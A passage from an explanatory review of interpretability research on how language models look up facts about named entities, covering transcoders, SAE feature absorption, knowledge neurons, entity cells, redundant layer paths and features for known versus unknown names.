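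The lookup in Pythia seems to be the kind of computation that a cross-layer transcoder would misrepresent, since the later MLP layers depend on what layer 2 computes. The transcoder could represent the whole lookup as one early "Michael Jordan" feature that writes each later layer's share of the output. Its graph would then imply that the lookup would still work if the connection between the layers were cut. The graph of the 18-layer model has a layer-1 feature for the pair "Michael Jordan". One could cut such connections in that model to test whether it really has finished recognizing the name by layer 1.

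### Changing the activations

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test of whether their local replacement model follows the original model. They made the same changes to activations in both models, with attention patterns frozen, and compared the effects on later layers. They tested changes along random directions, changes along the directions that features read, and changes to earlier features. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

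One layer later, the two models agreed reasonably well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the predicted change points about 37 degrees away from the true one. A prediction at that angle has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length, so most of the error at this stage comes from the direction.

After that, the errors compound, so the predicted direction of the change gradually gets worse and its predicted size can become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the replacement model does not rescale the residual stream in response to the change. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, although they reconstructed activations better. Separate transcoders matched the direction about as well as cross-layer ones, so collapsed chains can't be the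 whole explanation. For a lookup spread over five layers, the replacement model may predict the next step fairly well but the end result unreliably.

Rewording the prompt also changes the activations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the gap between GPT-2 and its dictionaries under rewording grew in later layers. This may overstate the trend, because the gap was measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate, and GPT-2's activations themselves grow with depth. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the most active features. In Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, about 14 or 15 of the top 20 remained on average. But the model's output can change too. GPT-2, the model they examined most closely, gave a different next token for 21% of these small changes, so the active features in a faithful dictionary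 should also change to some extent.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when a dictionary finds real features, it may divide them up differently from the model. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one SAE feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them, and features became less general as the dictionaries grew. The model may produce "during" in several distinct ways, but if the twelve prompts also share a step, no single feature represents it.

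Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but fails to fire on some tokens it should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It didn't fire on the token "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for "short" fired instead, and its output vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it had little effect if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of its output vector.

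They reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the way "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE merged the general feature into the specific one. Absorption also appeared in every SAE they tested on language models, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

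"Is Michael Jordan" always implies "plays basketball." Suppose the model represents Jordan as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for basketball and one for everything specific to him. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, would add 2 to an ordinary sparsity penalty. A single feature pointing along the sum would add only √2 ≈ 1.41. A large dictionary would therefore tend to include the basketball direction in its Jordan feature, so that its "plays basketball" feature doesn't activate on his name.

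An obscure player without a feature of his own would still activate "plays basketball". Someone comparing the two graphs might conclude that the model stores famous players individually and handles the rest through a shared attribute, even if it represents the sport the same way for both. A linear probe would help because it can detect the shared direction without requiring any one feature to be active. In the 18-layer model, Jordan's name did activate separate features for basketball, so absorption was incomplete.

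### What successful interventions show

Defenders of these methods can reply that interventions on groups of features usually have the predicted effect, as in the tests on Michael Jordan's sport and on state capitals. Grouping also reduces the problem of splitting, because a group can include both specific and general features. Ameisen and colleagues also tested individual features by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model.

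Some of this success is almost guaranteed, however. If one feature writes along the direction that another reads, suppressing the first lowers the second by simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are almost bound to confirm such direct links, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain. They also usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

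To explain fact lookup, researchers need to explain the direct link between the features for "Michael" and the feature for "Michael Jordan". If they suppress the first and the second turns off, they have learned how the transcoder combines the two names, but not how the MLP layer does. If the model then becomes less likely to say "basketball", this shows that it uses what the "Michael Jordan" feature writes, which is evidence about how the model uses the fact after lookup.

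A better test would gradually replace "Michael" with "Tim" in the input to an MLP layer at the "Jordan" position, and measure how strongly the layer's own output represents basketball at each stage. A feature for the exact pair "Michael Jordan" would weaken steadily and then switch off at its threshold. Neurons shared among many players might respond differently, and might even contribute some basketball signal for "Tim Jordan". If the transcoder matched the layer's output at every stage for many names, its features would be a fair description of the lookup, even if no single neuron corresponded to any of them.

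## Is a fact held in one neuron or spread over many layers?

A transcoder feature for "Michael Jordan" would be easier to trust if a single neuron in the model did the same job. Google DeepMind's team found little sign of such neurons in Pythia. Two 2026 studies that used different methods on newer models seem to disagree with each other. One reports single neurons that represent whole entities, and the other reports that recalling a single fact takes several layers and that the model can often reach the answer by more than one route.

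### Knowledge neurons

The idea that a handful of neurons hold a fact dates from 2022, when Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the method and re-examine it. For a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa", every neuron gets a score for how much it contributes to the right answer:

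score = w ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw)/∂w dγ

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, and P(γw) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is set to a fraction γ of w. The integral adds up the effect of raising the activation from zero to w. Neurons that score highly on many wordings of the same fact count as its knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues found two to five of them per fact, typically in the topmost layers. Setting them to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on the probabilities of most other tokens.

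The small number of knowledge neurons found for each fact is partly a result of the search method. In Niu and colleagues' version of the search, a neuron must reach 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts, and the researcher then raises or lowers the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain. Almost any consistent behaviour would yield a handful of neurons this way. When Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar in BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". They also found that changing knowledge neurons shifted the probabilities of answers but had only a limited effect on which answer ranked first.

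Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that edits a fact by changing the weights of an MLP layer. If an edit makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. If it outputs that dentists treat toothaches, it should also output that they treat tooth pain. ROME failed both tests, and Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge. The first test seems too strict for locating facts. These models recall facts from subject to attribute, so an edit could change the right place and still work in only one direction. The result about grammar is more damaging because it means that finding a few neurons for a fact is not evidence of a special store for facts.

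### A neuron for Barack Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, rather than varying the wording of one fact as Dai and colleagues did. They were looking for what they call *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron in the model at the last token of the name.

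Some neurons are always very active, so they first measured each neuron's average activation μ and its standard deviation σ on 399 prompts about other things. The standardised activation is

z = (a − μ) / σ

and the stability score of a neuron for an entity is

S = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with both taken over the prompts about that entity. A high score means that the neuron is much more active than usual and about equally active whatever the prompt asks. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

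They did this for 200 popular entities, mainly countries, cities, famous people and films, in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also everyday words.

One weakness of the score is that Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which they list as a limitation. A neuron with a z of 10 on one prompt and 12 on the other has an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 is much less active but scores about 900 because the two values are so close. With roughly half a million neurons in the model, some will have close values by chance. But chance can't be the main explanation, since it would produce candidates in all layers, and the candidates are concentrated in layers 0 to 5, which hold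 only a fifth of the neurons. The top neuron also stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities in the version of the model that Qwen's developers trained further to follow instructions.

The score also doesn't measure what else activates the neuron. In the published list, Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, as we would expect if the neuron detected that word. But the neuron for Paris stayed the same when Yona and colleagues wrote the name in other scripts, and the one for the FBI stayed the same when they spelled out the acronym. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" also led to the same neuron in layer 2. A detector for one sequence of tokens would not respond this way, so these neurons most likely respond to something more abstract than a spelling and, at least in some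 cases, broader than a single entity.

### Reversing the neuron and switching it on

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale anchored to how the model answers when an unfamiliar name replaces the real one. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, reversing the activation damaged recall of the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model in general.

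In the published list, all 16 neurons in layer 0 failed. Many of these belong to long names such as "Mary, Princess Royal and Countess of Harewood" and "Confederate States of America". One attention step probably can't assemble such a name, so the top neuron in layer 0 may have detected only part of it. Neurons for places passed more often than neurons for people (56 of 82 against 26 of 48). Those that passed include the neurons for Michael Jackson and Will Smith, whose names, like Michael Jordan's, consist of common parts.

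Yona and colleagues describe the result as showing that the neurons are necessary, which is more than the test can establish. If a neuron normally adds the vector a·w to the residual stream, multiplying its activation by −3 makes it add −3a·w instead, a change of four times its usual contribution. Suppose other neurons together add 3a·w. Removing this neuron would then take away only a quarter of the signal, but multiplying its activation by −3 would cancel all of it. The test therefore shows that the direction matters for the entity, but not how much of the signal comes from this neuron.

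The second experiment is more striking. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at X to the average over many entities. They then changed one neuron at that position to

m + α (v − m)

where m is the neuron's activation for the average entity, v is its activation for the real one, and α sets the strength. A question counted as answered if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer by this standard when it saw the real name. With the average entity alone it answered 1.8% of them, and with a neuron belonging to some other entity also 1.8%. With the right neuron it answered 63.3%. Using several neurons per entity hardly helped. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and several were enough for 42.

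Yona and colleagues picked the best of nine values of the strength α, ranging from 1 to 200, for each entity. This makes the result look better than it would with a fixed strength, but it can't account for the gap, because nine independent tries with a 1.8% chance each would succeed only about 15% of the time. A more serious concern is that the largest values push the neuron far beyond its activity on ordinary text. The average entity also contributes a good deal, since it already has the model processing some well-known person or place, and the neuron only has to specify which one.

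### Other models

The effects are much weaker outside Qwen2.5. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the filters for the injection test, and reversing the Obama neuron gave such noisy results that Yona and colleagues used London and Paris as their example. In the other model families, the top neurons were typically deeper and spread over more layers. The table shows how many of 200 entities had a neuron that passed the reversal test, and how many of those also passed an injection test using up to five neurons. The last column shows how often a different spelling or language led to the same neuron, in ten attempts per type of change.

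| Model | Passed reversal | Also passed injection | Same neuron for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | most of those tried |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

Even the good result for OLMo is qualified, because reversing its neurons also damaged recall of the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in Qwen's training data might explain the difference, but they haven't tested this. The existence of entity cells is well supported in one model, but these figures make it doubtful that language models in general look up facts this way.

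### The layers a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied whole layers, asking which ones must process a name before the model can give a particular attribute. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To test a layer, they took the vectors at the name's tokens after that layer and copied them into the same positions at all later layers, which prevented any further processing there. They call this *locking*. If the model still answers "German", the layer passes the test. The earliest layer that passes is the end of the path.

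Next they looked for layers before that point that the model did not need, a step they call *isolating*. Each layer on the path receives the output of the previous layer on the path, starting from Merkel's embedding. Every other layer receives activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, in place of Merkel. If the model still answers "German", it did not need information about Merkel in those other layers.

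A greedy search builds the path by jumping as far ahead as possible at each step. In Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg's illustration, the embedding can't jump straight to layer 5, because the model then answers "English". It can jump to layer 4, and the output of layer 4 can jump to layer 8. To find an alternative, they ran the search again without requiring the path to end where the first one did. For each of two models, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly.

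| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of the main path | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Average length, counting the embedding as a step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the alternative path | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

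The main paths end at about the layer where the sport became readable in Pythia. They nearly always contain more than one layer after the embedding, so no single layer turns the name into the attribute. The paths skip layers mostly in Qwen. In LLaMA, two thirds of the main paths use every layer up to the one where they end, and the paths skip less than one layer on average.

The last vector on the path often doesn't contain everything the model needs. Hochman and colleagues tested this by giving that vector to all later layers while the earlier ones processed "Bill Gates". LLaMA still gave the right answer in about 56% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the remaining cases, information from an earlier layer at the name must have reached the rest of the prompt directly, through attention. In about 15% of all paths, this was already true of layer 0, although Hochman and colleagues did not expect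 the attribute to exist so early. Perhaps the later tokens needed only part of the name at that stage, such as a surname that suggests a language, but nobody has checked.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across the parameters of several layers, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that several layers are needed to recall it. By their definition, a layer can be essential because it extracts part of the attribute, prepares the name for extraction, or converts the result into a usable form. A layer in their experiments also includes its attention heads. In Pythia, the heads in the first two layers were essential because they brought the first name to the surname, which requires no knowledge of athletes. Some layers on Merkel's path may do only this.

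### Redundant paths

The alternative paths are harder to explain away. In about four out of five cases, the model could produce the answer through a different, usually deeper set of layers. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other, and at least one such combination worked for about a third of the prompts in each model. Sometimes several layers in one path seemed to do what a single layer did in the other.

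A vector from an early layer can still be useful ten layers later, and Shone and Dunlap provide a possible reason. They moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If layers largely share a code, a later layer can use an early vector and build on it. Shone and Dunlap also report that facts reach the answer through several interpretable paths, although their paths consist of neurons.

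Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether models use the deeper paths in normal operation. The layers might perform the computation only when an experimenter feeds them the right input. The method also affects where the alternative paths end. When Hochman and colleagues held Merkel's vector constant in the skipped layers instead of feeding them Bill Gates's activations, the main paths hardly changed, but the alternatives ended about three or four layers later. Conflicting information may cause the model to determine the attribute sooner. A greedy search that looks for two paths per prompt will also miss others, so the true number could be higher.

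### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

Researchers had used corrupt-and-restore experiments, known as tracing, to decide which layers to edit. According to Hochman and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing a fact often works best somewhere other than where such methods locate it. Redundancy may help explain this mismatch. Niu and colleagues cite the Hase study as a reason to doubt that MLP weights hold facts the way a memory does.

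Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works if it changes a necessary step in the computation, whether or not the fact is stored there. Suppose a model computes Merkel's mother tongue through layers 1, 4 and 8, and layer 4 contributes most to the answer "German". Tracing would then point to layer 4. But an edit that makes layer 8 write "French" whenever it receives Merkel's vector could change the answer just as well, and might do so more reliably because fewer later layers could undo it.

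This explanation is plausible, but Hochman and colleagues did not edit any facts. They could have tested whether edits succeed more often in layers on a fact's path than in layers the path skips. If the deeper paths are real, deleting a fact should also be harder than replacing it, because a new answer only has to outweigh the old one, while a deletion has to block every route by which the model could still reach the old answer.

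A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Yona and colleagues trained a small vector that changed the model's answer about Obama's spouse when added at the layer of the Obama neuron. They trained it to leave other facts, such as his birthplace and party, unchanged. They tried this on only one person and one relation. The edit shows that the layer is a good place to intervene, but the original answer may well come from weights in later layers.

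### The return to neurons

Entity cells are part of a wider return to neurons in 2026. The earlier case against neurons rested partly on a poor comparison, according to Arora and colleagues. When researchers compared neurons with SAE features, they often used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves. They tested both on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between, say, "is" and "are". They kept a small circuit C, replaced everything else with averages, and measured the share of the behaviour that survived:

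share = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Each circuit was scored by how much of the model's preference for the right verb it reproduced, on a scale from the model with everything averaged to the whole model. For the same score, circuits built from activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from outputs. After Arora and colleagues also switched to a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which closed the gap with SAE features.

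Agreement is a rule of grammar, so this result is not evidence about facts. But Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand that had meaningful descriptions. These formed the same kinds of groups as Anthropic's transcoder features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations usually had the expected effect, and the "state" group was the only one that never changed the model's first choice. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. That neuron acts long after the model has read "Dallas", so it is part of how the model uses the fact.

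The two neurons in the "Dallas" group are more relevant to lookup. According to automatic descriptions, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is a neuron for Dallas. Yona and colleagues found a neuron for Dallas in Qwen2.5-7B that passed the reversal test, but in Llama-3.1-8B few neurons passed both tests. So at least for this city, the two studies agree that Llama relies on neurons that cover several places.

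Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of 13 public transcoders. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. Much of what these transcoders had learned was therefore a copy of the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This version predicted the model's outputs better than the transcoders did, even though it reproduced the activations less accurately.

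Such copies are rare in the early layers, where the model puts names together, so transcoders and neurons disagree most there. In the same study, neurons almost never picked out two-word phrases, which seems to contradict the entity cells, but the two studies used different tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled phrases from web text, and few were as well known as Barack Obama. They also required the phrase to appear where the neuron is most active. Yona and colleagues did not check this, so an entity cell could pass all their tests and still respond more strongly to something else. The number of neurons may matter too. Neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them on each token.

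Cammarata remarks that when an image network has little room, one neuron covers many kinds of car, and when it has more room, that neuron divides into several for particular cars. If language models do the same, we would expect the most famous people to get their own neurons first and everyone else to share. Cammarata describes a Trump neuron that also activates more weakly for MAGA hats, and a Titanic neuron that does the same for steam engines. But Cammarata says the figure of 90% of neurons having one main job depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

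Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the output in a particular case. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated topics if it is described by when it is active, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron that clearly adds a name's meaning could still respond to inputs that have little in common, so this result makes the output side of a lookup easier to interpret than the input side.

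A complete account of how a large model processes one name could involve a great many neurons, even if each had a sensible label. Tigges and colleagues describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, and the loss rose by 2.9%. In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

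### Can both findings be right?

Entity cells and multi-layer paths could play different roles in looking up a fact. A neuron in layer 2 could signal that the subject is Barack Obama, and the next few layers could use that signal to retrieve his wife, his birthplace and his party. Yona and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". The depths are about right, with the cells mostly in layers 1 to 4 and the main paths ending around layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen3.

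The injection experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. When one neuron makes the model name Obama's wife, later layers may have computed the answer from his identity. Or the neuron's output vector may already contain directions for "Michelle", "Hawaii" and so on, as in the teaching example with Michael Jordan and the Chicago Bulls. That would be single-step detokenization, limited to famous names. Reading the output vector, or blocking the later MLP layers at the placeholder, would distinguish these possibilities. Hochman and colleagues' results favour later computation, since the vector after the first layer or two was rarely enough, but those results come from other models.

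Hochman and colleagues found many alternative paths that bypass much of the early computation. This is a problem for the claim that the model can only reach facts about Obama through one neuron in layer 2. If that were true, a path that skips layer 2 should fail. Reversing a neuron doesn't reveal these alternatives, because its reversed output stays in the residual stream and would also disrupt the deeper layers that read it.

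However, the two studies overlap only on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 8B, where entity cells are weak. Qwen2.5-7B has the strongest cells, and nobody has published a search for redundant paths in it. It might have fewer such paths than those models, in which case the findings describe two kinds of model. If it has just as many, the cells would be one convenient route to a fact among several.

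Hochman and colleagues also looked for explicit identification of the entity along their paths, using the method that had translated the model's state for "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. The entity's full name appeared on only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen3. This is some evidence against the idea that the model always identifies the entity first. But the method requires the model to write out a name of several tokens from a single vector, and a neuron could mark an entity without making its name recoverable.

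For now, the division of labour is the best guess for well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the evidence suggests that several broader neurons identify an entity together.

### What this changes about Pythia

Google DeepMind's work on Pythia reported a result about that model and made a general argument about memorisation. Entity cells are mainly evidence against the broader conclusion people drew from the result, that early MLP layers have no individually meaningful units. One such cell in Qwen2.5-7B, a neuron for Obama, behaves much as a feature meaning "this is Barack Obama" should. Reversing it worsens answers about Obama but not those about Trump, and activating it at a placeholder often leads the model to recall the right facts.

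It also conflicts with the team's finding that the neurons that mattered for one of nine facts about Michael Jordan mostly didn't matter for the others. An entity cell should matter for all nine. The evidence on this point is thinner for Qwen, though, because Yona and colleagues mostly used two questions per entity. The results might differ because Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Pythia 2.8B and learned from far more text, so it could have room to dedicate a neuron to a famous person. They might also differ because the Pythia team ablated neurons rather than reversing them at several times their normal strength. None of Yona and colleagues' seven models is a Pythia model, so the original result stands until someone runs their search on Pythia 2.8B.

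The general argument still holds almost entirely. In the team's terms, "this is Barack Obama" is a microfeature, and they had allowed that a network could have a separate neuron for each person and still be, in effect, a lookup table. Finding an entity cell shows which row of the table is Obama's, but not why that row leads to Michelle and Hawaii. The redundant paths make a short account even less likely, because an explanation of only one path would miss another mechanism that can produce the same answer.

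The first half of the lookup now looks easier to explain. If one neuron in layer 2 recognises "Barack Obama", researchers can read its input weights and trace how the two halves of the name, its misspellings and its versions in other scripts all activate it. That is a much smaller problem than explaining five layers of 10,000 neurons each. But Obama is one of the most famous people in the world, so the same approach may not work for many of the 1,500 athletes in the Pythia study, who are far more obscure.

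## What can be learned about recall without explaining the lookup?

For most names, the lookup remains unexplained. Nanda and colleagues stopped trying to reverse-engineer it after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They argued that interpretability could probably be useful without an explanation of the lookup. They advise treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector, and studying what the vector contains and how later layers use it.

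### Names as long tokens

Nanda and colleagues call this vector a *multi-token embedding*. An ordinary embedding table has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, typically about 50,000. Nobody looks for the steps from "Jordan" to its embedding, because the table stores it. Researchers can still study the embeddings and find, for example, a direction for positive sentiment. On this view, the model also produces a vector for "Michael Jordan", in roughly the first 10% to 20% of its layers, and that vector has readable directions too.

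The analogy works fairly well for Pythia. The probe for an athlete's sport worked almost as well without the words before the name, so the name largely determines the vector, much as a token determines its embedding.

But nobody can print out a table of all strings of tokens, as one can with an embedding table, because 50,000 tokens form 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. Nanda and colleagues therefore apply the idea only to the names of known entities, a far smaller set. They concede that one could technically describe a whole language model as a lookup table, which would not be very productive. Restricting the idea to known names makes it usable, but researchers need a list of those names before they start.

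The model also has to treat a varying number of tokens as one name, such as two in "Michael Jordan" and three in "Queen Elizabeth II". If two famous people share a name, Nanda and colleagues guess that the model either ignores the less famous one or produces a combined vector that it later disambiguates using context. In about half of the cases in Hochman and colleagues' experiments, the last vector on the path did not contain everything the model needed, so reading the name's vector at one layer may miss part of what the model retrieves.

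### Known and unknown names

A multi-token embedding seems to contain information about whether the model recognises the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it knows nothing about.

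They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting known entities was

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

They calculated this separately for the four types of entity and ranked each feature by its lowest of the four scores, so a feature that was active on famous players but not famous songs would rank low. For unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

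The best features were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. The top feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, it declined to answer some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction to the residual stream, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

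These additions were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, and a push that strong could disrupt a model in many ways. A second test avoids the problem. If d is the "unknown" direction, with length 1, one can change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

so that no component can write along d. The model then declined far fewer questions, which suggests that it normally relies on this direction. The effects of steering were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

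The SAEs came from the base model, before its developers trained it to decline questions it can't answer. That later training seems to have used a signal the model already had.

The features also affect recall itself. The attention heads that fetch attributes, such as head 3 in layer 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. An attribution graph with frozen attention could not show this effect.

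### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they influence the answer. When the prompt isn't formatted as a conversation, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This completion is sensible because the name of a sport nearly always comes next in such a sentence. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him.

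In the graph for the apology, one path runs from features for sport to features for naming a sport. A stronger path leads to the apology through the "can't answer" features, which are active by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

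Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

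The circuit can misfire when a name is familiar but the model can't recall the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These features therefore seem to respond partly to how familiar a name is, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recall a particular fact about the person.

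Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features whose activity, just before a chat model began its answer, differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B had a ROC AUC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, it was active on, for example, statements that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature is informative, but a monitor that relied on it alone would miss many invented answers or flag many correct ones.

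### What a closed box can hide

If researchers can't read the lookup itself, they can't list every fact a model can recall. They can probe a name's vector for a sport or a birthplace, but only if they think of the name and the attribute first. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to verify that one has found all the facts the early layers supply. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This would give a reasonable estimate for common facts, but it would hardly register a fact that matters once in 10 million tokens. An auditor could be looking for a fact that rare, such as a private person's address.

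In a comment on the athlete study, a researcher writing as LawrenceC gave a purer example, the *canary string*. This is a random sequence of characters that dataset authors sometimes include to reveal whether a model has trained on the data, and language models can often reproduce it. LawrenceC expected a sufficiently wide SAE to find a feature for Michael Jordan, but could not see how an SAE would help with a random string, which has no internal structure.

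Tools that describe activations in words could reduce the need to know in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training and included details such as a user's occupation when the context implied it.

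Facts about famous people would be a hard case for this method, because both copies start with the original model's knowledge. The first copy could add that Jordan plays basketball even if the activation contained only his identity. It could also leave out his sport when the activation did contain it, because the second copy could infer the sport from his name. The description alone would therefore not show which attributes the model had retrieved at that point.

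Checking how a fact entered a decision seems more feasible. If later layers read "Texas" from the residual stream, researchers can replace it with "California" and see whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did, without knowing how the model got from Dallas to Texas. LawrenceC similarly hopes that we could recognise the circuits that use a model's facts even if we never learn how it assembles them, or even what all of them are. This would be enough if no dangerous capability depends mainly on the memorised part, but that is an assumption about future models that the work on athletes cannot test.

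### How much the failure should count

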